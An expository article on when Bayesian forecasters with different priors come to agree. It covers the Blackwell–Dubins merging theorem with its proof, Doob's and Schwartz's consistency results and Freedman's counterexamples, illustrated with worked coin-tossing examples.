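# When two Bayesian forecasters end up with the same forecasts: merging of predictive distributions

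## Priors, posteriors, forecasts and the distance between them

In Bayesian statistics, opinions merge when forecasters who start from different beliefs come to issue nearly the same forecasts as they observe the same data. A Bayesian analysis begins from a probability distribution that the analyst chooses, and two competent analysts may choose differently. If their forecasts come together anyway, the choice matters only for a while. Stewart and Nielsen's *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* describes merging results as the basis of the usual Bayesian reply to the complaint that personal probability is subjective. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic theorem in 1962. Diaconis and Freedman's *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (1986) connected merging to the separate question of whether a Bayesian who collects more and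 more data ends up believing the truth. Later work examines how quickly forecasts come together, and what happens when forecasters can compute their beliefs only approximately.

### From a prior to a forecast

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions for the data, one for each value of an unknown parameter θ. For a coin, θ is the probability of heads, and the tosses are independent given θ. A Bayesian describes uncertainty about θ with a probability distribution over its possible values, called the prior before the data are observed and the posterior afterward. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior by multiplying the prior density at each value of θ by the probability of the observed data under that value, then rescaling so that the total probability is one.

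A forecast takes one more step. Write x₁, …, xₙ for the observations so far and π(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) for the posterior. The predictive distribution of the next observation, as Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, write it, is

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ, θ) dπ(θ | x₁, …, xₙ).

Each value of θ gives its own forecast, and the Bayesian averages these forecasts, weighting each by the posterior probability of its θ. Standard frequentist practice would instead pick a single estimate of θ to plug into the model. For a coin, the model's forecast of heads is θ itself, so the Bayesian forecast is the posterior mean of θ.

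The tosses are independent given θ, but averaging over θ makes them dependent in the Bayesian's forecasts, so a head now raises the forecast probability of heads on the next toss. Fortini and Petrone explain that this dependence arises because each toss carries information about the others, not because the tosses physically affect one another. A forecaster who treated the tosses as unconditionally independent would learn nothing from them and keep making the same forecast. In their view, the predictive distribution is a rule for learning from data and need not resemble the mechanism that produces the data.

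### Two forecasters and one coin

QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives an example in which two forecasters watch tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.65. Neither knows this probability, θ, and each starts with a beta prior over it. The Beta(a, b) prior has density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ and mean a/(a + b). The sceptic's prior is Beta(1, 8), with density 8(1 − θ)⁷, which puts most of its weight on coins that rarely land heads. The optimist's prior is Beta(8, 1), with density 8θ⁷, the mirror image. The forecast of heads is the mean, so the sceptic's first forecast is 1/9 and the optimist's is 8/9.

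Now suppose that n tosses produce k heads. A coin with parameter θ gives that particular sequence probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying by the prior density only adds exponents:

θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ × θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = θᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹.

The right-hand side has the beta form again, so the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Each head adds one to the first parameter, and each tail adds one to the second. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Conjugate priors*, work through an example with a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), and a bent coin that shows 8 heads in 12 tosses. The posterior is Beta(9, 5), so the forecast probability of heads on the next toss is 9/14.

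After n tosses with k heads, the sceptic's forecast of heads is (1 + k)/(9 + n) and the optimist's is (8 + k)/(9 + n). In QuantEcon's simulated run of 600 tosses, the coin landed heads 386 times. The sceptic's posterior is then Beta(387, 222) and the optimist's is Beta(394, 215), which gives forecasts of 387/609 and 394/609, or 0.6355 and 0.6470. Their forecasts began almost 0.78 apart and now differ by 7/609, about 0.011.

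The gap after n tosses is always 7/(n + 9), regardless of the number of heads, k. It falls to 0.24 after 20 tosses and 0.064 after 100. The gap doesn't depend on k because the parameters of each beta prior add up to 9. If the sums differed, the gap would depend on k but would still shrink to zero. With these priors, the sceptic and the optimist would agree just as closely if the "coin" were a machine that alternated strictly between heads and tails. After 600 such tosses, both would forecast heads with a probability close to one half, and their forecasts would differ by about 0.011. Both would be using the wrong model, since the next result would already be settled.

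### When a posterior finds the parameter

A prior is consistent at a value θ if, when the data come from θ, the posterior concentrates in every neighbourhood of θ with probability one. For coin tossing, Diaconis and Freedman show that a prior is consistent at θ exactly when it puts positive probability on every open interval around θ. Both beta priors are therefore consistent at 0.65, however badly they start, but a prior spread evenly over the values from 0 to 1/2 is not. Someone with that prior who watches the 0.65-coin will become increasingly sure that the value is just below 1/2, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior and so cannot give probability to values above 1/2 that started with none.

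Consistency relates one forecaster's beliefs to the true value, whereas merging compares two forecasters with each other and is defined without reference to a true value. For example, two forecasters who are both certain that a coin has θ = 0.30 agree perfectly from the start, but if the true value is 0.65, they stay wrong however many tosses they see.

### Ways of being close, and ways of being far apart

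To say that two forecasts come together one needs a distance between probability distributions. The usual choice is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to any one event:

d(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|, taken over all events A.

The total variation distance between P and Q ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1. A single coin toss has only two outcomes, so if one forecast gives heads a probability of 0.30 and the other gives it 0.75, the distance between them is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45. Stewart and Nielsen, following Blackwell and Dubins, say that two forecasters merge if this distance between their updated distributions goes to zero.

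Weak convergence is less demanding than convergence in total variation. A sequence of distributions Pₙ converges weakly to P if the average of f under Pₙ tends to the average of f under P for every bounded continuous function f. As tosses of the 0.65-coin accumulate, the sceptic's posterior converges weakly to the distribution that puts all its probability on the single point 0.65, which is what it means for the posterior to be consistent. But the total variation distance between the two stays at 1 after any number of tosses, because the posterior is a beta distribution, which gives the exact value 0.65 probability zero, while the point distribution gives it probability one. Two forecasts merge weakly if the average of each bounded continuous function under one approaches its average under the other, whether or not either forecast converges.

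Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Suppose one forecaster's prior for the chance of heads is uniform from 0 to 1/2 and another's is uniform from 0 to 1. The half-range forecaster's distribution over sequences of tosses is absolutely continuous with respect to the full-range forecaster's. The reverse fails, because the full-range forecaster gives probability one half to the event that the long-run share of heads is above 1/2, and the half-range forecaster gives it zero. For the sceptic and the optimist, absolute continuity holds in both directions, so they rule out the same events even if they assign very different probabilities to the rest.

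At the opposite extreme, P and Q are mutually singular if some event has probability one under P and zero under Q. For example, suppose one coin lands heads with probability 0.30 and another with probability 0.75, and each is tossed forever. The distributions of the two sequences are mutually singular because the share of heads converges to 0.30 with probability one for the first coin and probability zero for the second.

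### The next toss and the whole future

A one-step forecast is the predictive distribution of the next observation. A whole-future forecast is the predictive distribution of the infinite sequence of future observations, and it covers events such as "the next ten tosses are all heads" or "the share of heads settles above 0.6". Every event about the next toss is also an event about the whole future, so the total variation distance between two forecasters' whole-future forecasts is at least as large as the distance between their one-step forecasts, and it can be much larger.

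QuantEcon illustrates this with a forecaster who is certain that θ = 0.30 and another who is certain that θ = 0.75. Neither ever updates, so their one-step forecasts stay 0.45 apart and their whole-future forecasts stay at the maximum distance of 1. The sceptic and the optimist do learn, but after 600 tosses, when their one-step forecasts are only 0.011 apart, their whole-future forecasts are still 0.23 apart. Someone betting on the long-run share of heads might notice the remaining disagreement, though someone betting on one toss at a time hardly would.

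### Probability one, according to whom

Results about consistency and merging usually hold "with probability one", or "almost surely", which means they can fail for exceptional sequences of data that together have probability zero. This probability can be calculated under different distributions. Two choices are common, and they lead to different theorems.

One is the forecaster's own. Before seeing any data, the sceptic has a distribution over infinite sequences of tosses, the one that results from drawing θ from Beta(1, 8) and then tossing a coin with that θ for ever. The other answer is the distribution of the tosses for a fixed true parameter, here the 0.65-coin. These two distributions are mutually singular. For the 0.65-coin the share of heads settles at 0.65 with probability one. For the sceptic it settles at exactly 0.65 with probability zero, because a beta prior spreads its probability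 continuously and no single value receives any. Hence something can be certain from the sceptic's standpoint and still fail on every sequence that the 0.65-coin is at all likely to produce. QuantEcon makes the point about its own simulation: the Blackwell–Dubins theorem promises merging with probability one by the forecasters' lights, and so it does not cover a run of tosses from a coin fixed at 0.65. (The one-step gap of 7/(n + 9) needs no such theorem, since it is plain arithmetic and holds on every sequence.)

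Diaconis and Freedman illustrate the issue with an older theorem of Joseph Doob, by which a Bayesian can be sure, according to the prior, that the posterior will converge to the true parameter. A frequentist judges a method by how it would perform under each possible true value, and so wants to know at which values the posterior converges. Doob's theorem does not identify them, because it guarantees convergence only for almost every value according to the prior.

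The choice of standpoint also follows a division that Diaconis and Freedman draw among Bayesians. Those they call classical, including Bayes and Laplace, think there is a true parameter to be found. For subjectivists such as Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, probabilities are degrees of belief and there is no objective probability model, so "the distribution for the true θ" does not refer to anything. A subjectivist can still ask whether people with different priors will come to agree, because that question needs only the forecasters' own probabilities. But one forecaster may be certain that their forecasts will merge while the other is not, so Stewart and Nielsen distinguish merging with probability one for Q from merging from the perspectives of both P and Q.

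### Does consistency make forecasts agree?

Suppose that two posteriors are both consistent at the true parameter. Do the two forecasters then issue the same forecasts?

If two forecasters' posteriors concentrate on the same θ, their forecasts for the next toss of a coin converge, because each forecast is a posterior mean. Their forecasts for the whole future may not converge in total variation distance. Suppose Ada's prior gives positive probability to every rational number between 0 and 1 (she lists them in some order and gives the first probability 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on) and none to any other value, while Ben's prior is uniform. Every interval contains rational numbers, so both priors put positive probability on every interval. By the criterion above, both are therefore consistent at every θ strictly between 0 and 1, and their one-step forecasts converge. But Ada is certain that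 the long-run share of heads will be rational, and Ben is certain that it will be irrational. No finite run of tosses can change either belief, so their whole-future forecasts always remain at distance 1.

Ada and Ben disagree about an event that no one could ever check, so total variation over the whole future may be too strict a standard. Comparing forecasts of the next toss alone may be too lenient. Weak merging lies between the two, because it compares forecasts of the whole future but only through bounded continuous functions. Diaconis and Freedman proved a theorem about weak merging that covers models far more complicated than a coin. It requires that different values of θ give different distributions for the data, and that θ and the distribution it gives vary continuously with each other. Under these conditions, if one forecaster's prior is consistent at every value of θ, a second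 forecaster with any other prior can be sure that their forecasts will merge weakly. Conversely, if a prior leads to weak merging with every other prior, in this same sense, it is consistent.

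## Blackwell and Dubins, 1962: agreement about the whole future

In *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (2018), Vovk traces the idea that shared data bring forecasts together at least as far back as de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937). De Finetti considered two people forecasting a sequence of yes-or-no outcomes. He assumed that their opinions are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a run of outcomes doesn't depend on their order. The sceptic and the optimist have exchangeable opinions, since the probability each gives to a run of tosses depends only on its length and the number of heads. De Finetti also had to exclude people who are nearly certain of the coin's bias from the start, because they hardly learn from the tosses.

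Leonard Savage proved his own version in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). According to Nielsen's *Essays on Learning and Induction* (2019), Savage assumed that people observe independent repetitions of one process, such as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. An unknown bias seems to be an objective probability, which Savage wanted to avoid. He could avoid it because de Finetti had shown that anyone with exchangeable opinions about an endless sequence of tosses forecasts exactly as if they had a prior over an unknown bias.

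Both results apply only to observations of a special kind. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins removed that restriction in "Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information" (1962). Vovk thinks theirs appears to be the first general mathematical result on the subject.

### The theorem

Let P and Q be two forecasters' distributions over infinite sequences of observations. After n observations, each forecaster conditions on what has happened, which gives the whole-future forecasts Pₙ and Qₙ. Write dₙ for the total variation distance between them. Blackwell and Dubins proved the following:

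If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then dₙ → 0 with Q-probability one.

The observations can depend on one another in any way, and their distribution can change over time. The theorem needs probabilities to be countably additive, a condition discussed at the end of this section. Blackwell and Dubins also assumed that conditioning on the past always produces a proper probability distribution over the future. This assumption holds for coin tosses and ordinary numerical measurements, and Nielsen proves the theorem without it.

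*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) interprets "with Q-probability one" to mean that forecaster Q is certain, before seeing any data, that the two forecasts will merge. It adds that absolute continuity is a natural condition under this Bayesian interpretation. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, describe a second interpretation, in which Q is the process that generates the data and P is somebody's belief about it. The theorem then implies that P's forecasts eventually become accurate. For a coin with an unknown bias, though, absolute continuity is much harder to satisfy under the second interpretation than under the first.

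### The proof

The proof depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to the data so far. When each observation has finitely many possible values, it is

Zₙ = Q(x₁, …, xₙ) / P(x₁, …, xₙ).

If Zₙ is 3, Q gave the observed history three times the probability that P gave it.

**The likelihood ratio is a martingale under P.** This means that P's expectation of the next value of the ratio is always its present value. To check this, weight each possible next value by P's probability for the observation x that would produce it:

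Σ P(x | past) × Q(past, x) / P(past, x) = Σ Q(past, x) / P(past) = Q(past) / P(past) = Zₙ.

The sums run over the possible next observations. Any observation that has probability zero under P drops out of the first sum, but it also has probability zero under Q, so omitting it doesn't change the total.

A nonnegative martingale converges with probability one. Because Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, it has a density Z with respect to P on the infinite sequences, so Q(A) is the average under P of Z × 1_A, where 1_A is 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise. Zₙ is then P's expectation of Z given the first n observations, and it converges to Z with P-probability one. It also converges to Z with Q-probability one, because every event with probability zero under P has probability zero under Q.

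**The distance is a ratio of conditional expectations.** Write Eₙ for P's expectation given the first n observations. By Bayes' rule, Qₙ(A) = Eₙ[Z × 1_A] / Zₙ. The forecast Qₙ therefore has density Z/Zₙ with respect to Pₙ. Total variation distance is half the average amount by which this density differs from 1, so

dₙ = ½ Eₙ|Z/Zₙ − 1| = Eₙ|Z − Zₙ| / (2Zₙ).

The two forecasters' predictions are therefore close when, under P, the likelihood ratio is expected to move little relative to its present value, even if that value is not near 1.

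The denominator converges to 2Z, which is positive with Q-probability one. Z may be 0 on some sequences that are possible under P, but Q gives the set of all such sequences probability zero, because Q's probability for the set is the average of Z over it. The theorem therefore guarantees merging with Q-probability one, but not with P-probability one.

**The numerator goes to zero.** QuantEcon's lecture proves this by splitting Z into a bounded part and a remainder. Nielsen has a shorter argument. Since Zₙ is P's expectation of Z, the amounts by which Z might exceed Zₙ and fall short of it balance on average, and Eₙ|Z − Zₙ| is twice the expected shortfall. Pick a small number ε, and let Bₙ be the event that Z falls short of Zₙ by more than ε. If Bₙ doesn't happen, the shortfall is at most ε. If it does, the shortfall is at most Zₙ, because Z can't be negative. Hence

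Eₙ|Z − Zₙ| ≤ 2ε + 2Zₙ Pₙ(Bₙ).

Because Zₙ converges to Z, on almost every sequence the shortfall eventually stays at or below ε, and the probability under Pₙ that it has already reached that stage goes to one. So Pₙ(Bₙ) goes to zero, and the numerator is eventually no larger than about 2ε. Since ε is arbitrary, the numerator goes to zero, and so does dₙ.

The distance need not shrink at every step, even on average. QuantEcon gives an example with five possible states of the world. P gives each state probability 1/5, while Q gives them 0, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5, so the initial distance is 0.2. The first observation reveals whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last three. The expected distance after this observation is 0.3 under P and 0.233 under Q. The second observation reveals the state and ends the disagreement.

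### Agreement that only one forecaster expects

The half-range forecaster has a uniform prior from 0 to 1/2, and the full-range forecaster has a uniform prior from 0 to 1. The half-range forecaster's distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the full-range forecaster's, but not vice versa. The theorem therefore implies that the half-range forecaster assigns probability 1 to their forecasts merging.

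The full-range forecaster is not. After n tosses, this forecaster gives probability r to a long-run share of heads above 1/2, and the half-range forecaster gives it zero. The distance between them is therefore at least r, and QuantEcon shows that it is exactly r. If θ is below 1/2, r goes to zero and the forecasts merge. If θ is above 1/2, r goes to 1. The lecture simulates 40 sequences of 3,000 tosses, each with θ drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and at the end of every sequence the distance is within 0.0034 of its limit. Before the first toss, the full-range forecaster expects the distance after n tosses to be 1/2, for every n.

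Each distribution must be absolutely continuous with respect to the other for both forecasters to be certain that their forecasts will merge. The proof then also works with P and Q exchanged.

Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved a general result that covers the cases in between. Any distribution P is a mixture of a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q and a part that is mutually singular with Q. Suppose the first part has weight δ and Q gives positive probability to every finite history to which P does. Then P gives probability δ to the distance going to 0 and probability 1 − δ to its going to 1. P therefore gives probability zero to any other outcome, such as the distance settling at 0.6 or never converging. For the full-range forecaster, δ is 1/2.

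### The sceptic and the optimist again

The sceptic's and the optimist's distributions are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, so both are certain that they will merge. Let Q be the sceptic and P the optimist. If the share of heads settles at s, the likelihood ratio converges to the ratio of the two prior densities at s:

Z = 8(1 − s)⁷ / 8s⁷ = ((1 − s)/s)⁷.

In the run of 600 tosses with 386 heads, QuantEcon finds that the logarithm of Zₙ is −4.07, so the sceptic had given the observed sequence about 1/59 of the probability that the optimist had given it. If the share of heads settles at 0.65 as the tosses continue, the ratio settles at about 0.013 rather than 1. The sceptic's poor early forecasts permanently lower the ratio, but once it has almost stopped changing, the two forecasts of what comes next are almost the same.

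The distance between their whole-future forecasts equals the distance between their posteriors. It is at least that large because both forecasters think the long-run share of heads will equal θ, so any disagreement about θ is also a disagreement about the future. It can't be larger, because they differ only about θ and use the same model to get from θ to the tosses.

Before the first toss, they disagree most about whether the share of heads will settle below one half. The sceptic gives this probability 0.996 and the optimist 0.004, so the distance is 0.99. After 600 tosses the distance is 0.23, although their forecasts of the next toss differ by only 0.011. Each posterior then has a standard deviation of about 0.02, and their means differ by a little over half of that, so the two curves are still visibly apart.

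The gap between the means shrinks like 1/n, but the width of the posteriors shrinks only like 1/√n. The whole-future distance depends on the gap relative to the width, so it also shrinks like 1/√n. QuantEcon calculates the average of this distance over all possible runs of the 0.65-coin, and the table lists these averages beside the one-step gap of 7/(n + 9).

| Tosses | One-step gap | Average whole-future distance |
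|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.519 |
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.255 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.183 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.058 |

For large n, the average whole-future distance is close to 5.85/√n, so it takes about 340,000 tosses to fall to 0.01. The one-step gap falls to 0.01 after 691 tosses.

The theorem concerns sequences drawn from a forecaster's own distribution. The lecture simulates 80 such sequences, drawing θ from the sceptic's prior for each one and then tossing a coin with that θ. The average distance is 0.489 after 500 tosses and 0.299 after 2,000. The slowest sequences to merge have θ below 0.004, where the optimist's prior density is so small that the optimist's forecasts approach the sceptic's only after a great many tails.

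### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem doesn't cover tosses of a coin fixed at 0.65, so it can't explain why the sceptic and the optimist moved closer together in the run of 600. QuantEcon points instead to the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. When the tosses come from a fixed coin, each forecaster's posterior comes close in total variation to a normal distribution centred on the observed share of heads. That distribution is the same for both forecasters, so their posteriors also come close to each other.

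The fixed coin is also a problem when Q is interpreted as the true process. Let Q be the distribution of tosses of the 0.65-coin and P the sceptic's distribution. Q is not absolutely continuous with respect to P, and the distance between their whole-future forecasts is 1 after any number of tosses, even though the sceptic's forecast of the next toss converges to 0.65. The sceptic's whole-future forecasts would merge with Q's only if the sceptic's prior gave positive probability to exactly 0.65. A prior over a short list of values that included 0.65 could do that, but no prior with a density can.

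Mutually singular forecasters never merge if they agree on which finite histories are possible. Some event has probability one under P and zero under Q, and conditioning on any history that both consider possible leaves both probabilities unchanged, so the distance is 1 at every stage. This applies to the pair in which one forecaster is certain of 0.30 and the other of 0.75. It also applies to Ada and Ben, even though their one-step forecasts converge.

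The difference between merging and permanent disagreement can be hard to see in the early forecasts. In another of QuantEcon's examples, both forecasters think the observations are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. P thinks every observation has mean 0, and Q thinks the m-th observation has mean 2/m. Neither learns from the data, since each treats the observations as independent with known means. Their whole-future forecasts still merge, because Q's means for the remaining observations approach 0. The distance between these forecasts falls from 0.80 at the start to 0.08 after 100 observations.

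Suppose Q's means are 2/√m instead. The forecasters disagree about the first observation as much as before, and they still come to agree about the next one, but the distance between their whole-future forecasts is always 1. The difference follows from a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1948. For normal observations like these, the two distributions are absolutely continuous with respect to each other if the squares of the differences in means have a finite sum, and mutually singular if they don't. In the earlier example the squares were 4/m², which have a finite sum, but here they are 4/m, and their sum is infinite.

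### Why absolute continuity is nearly necessary

Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni show that no substantially weaker condition would be enough. If P gives positive probability to every finite history and P merges with Q, then Q must be absolutely continuous with respect to P. This holds even though their definition of merging is weaker than the convergence Blackwell and Dubins prove. It requires only that, under Q, the probability that the distance exceeds any given positive amount goes to zero.

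Nielsen credits the converse to Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who published it in 1994, and gives a short proof. Suppose that Q is not absolutely continuous with respect to P. Then some event A has probability zero under P and, say, 0.1 under Q. The probability of A under P stays zero after any data, so the distance between the forecasts is always at least the current probability of A under Q. The expected value of that probability under Q is 0.1 at every later stage. If merging had probability one under Q, the average distance would go to zero, but it can't fall below 0.1. In fact, the probability of merging under Q is at most 0.9.

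The condition on finite histories is needed because Bayes' rule gives no forecast after a history that had probability zero. If forecaster P is certain that the first toss will be tails and forecaster Q is certain that it will be heads, P has to make up a new forecast when heads comes up, and could copy Q's. They would then agree completely, although their original distributions were mutually singular.

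### Opinions that are only finitely additive

A probability is countably additive if, for any infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Finite additivity requires this only for finite lists. Savage's axioms for rational preference guarantee only finite additivity, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't cover everyone who satisfies them.

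Pomatto and colleagues construct such a case. Forecaster Q is certain that a coin is fair and will stay fair. Forecaster P assigns probability 1/2 to that hypothesis and 1/2 to the hypothesis that the coin is fair for now but will land only tails from some date on. P has no idea when the change would come and assigns probability zero to each date, even if a change is assumed. Countable additivity would rule this out, because the probabilities of the dates, given a change, would have to add up to one.

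Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, since P gives every event at least half the probability that Q gives it. Q gives probability 1 to the event that heads comes up infinitely often, and P gives it probability 1/2. Suppose that heads keeps coming up. Each new head rules out every earlier date for the change. If P had given the possible dates probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, its probability of a change would fall toward zero. But P gives each date probability zero, so ruling dates out leaves its probability of a change as it was. P still gives infinitely many heads probability 1/2 after any number of tosses, so the distance between the two forecasts never falls below 1/2.

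The theorem fails here because P is a mixture of two different opinions that give every finite history the same probability, so no data can favour one over the other. Pomatto and colleagues prove that, for coin tosses, an opinion merges with every opinion that is absolutely continuous with respect to it unless the first opinion is such a mixture. (Absolute continuity is slightly stronger here than usual. If P's probabilities for a sequence of events go to zero, Q's must as well.) No countably additive distribution is such a mixture, and neither are many distributions that are only finitely additive, so countable additivity is sufficient for the Blackwell–Dubins conclusion but not necessary.

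The same distinction determines whether a tester can expose a forecaster who knows nothing. Suppose a self-described expert announces a distribution over infinite sequences of tosses. The tester has already specified which finite histories would lead to rejection for each possible announcement, and an honest expert must assign a probability of less than 5% to being rejected. If the expert may announce any opinion allowed by Savage's axioms, Pomatto and colleagues prove that, for any such test, an ignorant expert can choose the announcement at random so as to pass with a probability as close to 95% as desired, whatever the data.

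If the tester allows only opinions for which the Blackwell–Dubins conclusion holds, a simple test works. The tester picks one infinite sequence in advance and rejects an opinion if the data follow that sequence until the opinion gives the observed history a probability below 5%. Every allowed opinion eventually gives the opening stretch of the sequence a probability that low. An expert who chooses at random from a finite list of announcements is therefore certain to fail if the data follow the tester's sequence for long enough. Some excluded opinions give every opening stretch a probability above 5%, so this test can never reject them.

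## When a posterior finds the true parameter, 1949 to 1986

Joseph Doob published the first general theorem on consistency in 1949, thirteen years before Blackwell and Dubins published theirs on merging.

### Doob's theorem and its exceptional set

Suppose the observations are independent draws from a distribution P_θ, and different values of θ give different distributions. By Doob's theorem, as stated in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018), the posterior is consistent at every θ in some set of prior probability one. The theorem otherwise requires only technical measurability conditions, and the parameter can even be infinite-dimensional.

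The proof uses a martingale again. Suppose θ is drawn from the prior and the data are then drawn from P_θ. For any neighbourhood, let g(θ) be 1 if θ lies in it and 0 otherwise. The posterior probability of the neighbourhood is the forecaster's current expectation of g(θ). It is a martingale, because the expected value of the forecaster's next expectation is the current one, and it converges to the expectation of g(θ) given the infinite sequence of data. That sequence determines θ. By the law of large numbers, the share of observations falling in any set A converges to P_θ(A). These shares determine P_θ, and P_θ determines θ. The posterior probability of the neighbourhood therefore converges to 1 if θ is in it and to 0 if not. Repeating the argument for a countable list of neighbourhoods gives consistency. Miller notes that the hard part is showing that the rule for recovering θ from the data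 is measurable, which conditional expectations require.

Because the argument draws θ from the prior, the posterior can still fail on an exceptional set of values, provided that the set has prior probability zero. Critics of the theorem point to a prior with all its mass on one point, which satisfies the theorem but is inconsistent everywhere else. Miller replies that a well-chosen prior does much better, because the exceptional set has zero volume if θ has finitely many dimensions and the prior density is positive everywhere. He concedes that the theorem can't show whether any particular value belongs to the set.

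Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, gives an example in which the exceptional set is a single value. The parameter lies between 1 and 2, with 1 included and 2 excluded. If θ = 1, the data are uniform between 0 and 1, and for any other θ they are uniform between 0 and 2/θ. The prior is uniform. Suppose that the truth is θ = 1, so that every observation is below 1. A value of θ above 1 gives n such observations a density of (θ/2)ⁿ, which is largest for θ near 2. The value 1 would fit better still, but it has prior probability zero. The posterior therefore piles up near 2, at the wrong end of the range. A prior that reserved some positive probability for exactly 1 would be consistent there. (The forecasts come out right anyway, because a θ near 2 also makes the data nearly uniform between 0 and 1.)

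### Support and the Kullback–Leibler divergence

The support of a prior is the set of parameter values whose neighbourhoods all have positive prior probability. Freedman (1963) showed in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* that when the observations have only finitely many possible values, as with a coin or a die, the posterior is consistent exactly at the values in the support. Diaconis and Freedman report the same equivalence for smooth families with finitely many parameters. Schwartz's family is not smooth in this sense, because the parameter values 1 and 1.99 are far apart but give almost the same distribution.

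With infinitely many parameters, membership of the support is no longer enough. Schwartz found a stronger condition that is, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P₀ with density p₀ and another distribution P with density p, it is

KL(P₀, P) = E₀[log(p₀(X)/p(X))],

where the average is over observations X drawn from P₀. It is zero if P = P₀ and positive otherwise, and it isn't symmetric in its two arguments. It measures how fast data from P₀ count against P. By the law of large numbers, the likelihood of P relative to P₀ shrinks roughly like exp(−n KL(P₀, P)). The divergence from the 0.65-coin is 0.0457 for a fair coin and 0.0053 for a 0.60-coin. After 600 tosses, the relative likelihood is typically about 10⁻¹² for the fair coin but still about 0.04 for the 0.60-coin.

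Schwartz proved that the posterior is consistent at θ₀ under two conditions:

- For every ε > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the set of θ with KL(P_θ₀, P_θ) < ε.
- For every neighbourhood U of θ₀, there are statistical tests that tell θ₀ from the values outside U, with error probabilities that go to zero uniformly over those values.

The posterior probability of the values outside U is a ratio, and each condition bounds one part of it. The denominator is the average over the prior of the likelihood relative to θ₀. Values with divergence below ε have positive prior probability, and their contribution alone eventually keeps this average above exp(−2nε). The numerator is the contribution of the values outside U, and the tests imply that it eventually falls below exp(−nr) for some positive r. Since ε can be chosen smaller than r/2, the ratio goes to zero.

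The example with the exceptional value 1 satisfies the condition on divergence, because the divergence equals log(2/θ), which vanishes as θ approaches 2. It fails the condition on tests, because no test can separate 1 from values arbitrarily close to 2. If the parameter is the distribution itself and closeness means weak convergence, suitable tests always exist. *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (Bariletto and Walker, 2025) states that the divergence condition is then sufficient by itself. Shalizi's notebook *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* (2008) notes that the assumptions behind such theorems are usually strong enough to make non-Bayesian methods converge too.

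Even with one parameter, the posterior can be inconsistent when the prior puts positive probability on every neighborhood of the truth. In another of Schwartz's examples, θ runs from 0 to 1/2, the densities are continuous, and P_θ approaches P₀ in total variation as θ goes to 0. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P₀ increases as θ gets close to 0, so values somewhat further from the truth fit long runs of data better than values very near it. The posterior is consistent at 0 under a uniform prior but not under a prior whose density falls off steeply enough near 0, although 0 is in the support of both priors.

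### Freedman's counterexamples

Diaconis and Freedman describe the simplest infinite-dimensional problem as rolling an infinite die. Each observation is a positive integer, and the unknown parameter is the list of probabilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on. Freedman's 1963 paper shows that the posterior can converge to the wrong distribution in this problem, even when the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. If the true distribution gives positive probability to infinitely many integers, then for any wrong distribution there is such a prior whose posterior converges to that wrong distribution with probability one.

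For instance, the data may be geometric with parameter 1/4, so that the integer i has probability (1/4)(3/4)ⁱ⁻¹, while the posterior settles on the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. Let Tₘ be the true distribution cut off after the integer m and rescaled to sum to one. In a simplified version of the construction, the prior gives probability 1/2 to the wrong geometric distribution and divides the other half among T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, with Tₘ getting weight proportional to exp(−3ᵐ). As m grows, Tₘ approaches the truth, so every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability.

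But a single observation above m rules out Tₘ. After 1,000 observations the largest is typically about 25, so the only cut-off distributions left are those with m of about 25 or more. Their combined prior weight is around exp(−3²⁵), where the exponent is more than 800 billion. Each observation divides the likelihood of the wrong geometric distribution, relative to the truth, by 9 on average, which comes to about exp(−2,200) after 1,000 observations. That is still far more than the prior weight of the remaining cut-off distributions, and the imbalance grows with more data. A forecaster with this prior therefore becomes certain that the integer 1 has probability three quarters, even though it appears only about a quarter of the time.

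This prior fails Schwartz's condition because it puts no probability within a divergence of 2 of the truth. The divergence from the truth is infinite for every Tₘ, because the truth allows integers that Tₘ forbids, and it is log 9, about 2.2, for the wrong geometric distribution. But the condition isn't necessary for consistency. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on in place of exp(−3ᵐ), the posterior would converge to the truth, even though the divergences would not change. Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, gives a more ordinary example, in which the data come from an interval of known length and unknown position. The divergence between any two positions is infinite, yet the posterior is consistent.

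Freedman's explanation is that a finite sample contains information about only finitely many integers, while the forecaster has to draw conclusions about all of them. Conclusions about the rest have to come from the prior, and the posterior fails if the prior has a "serious prejudice about the shape of the tails".

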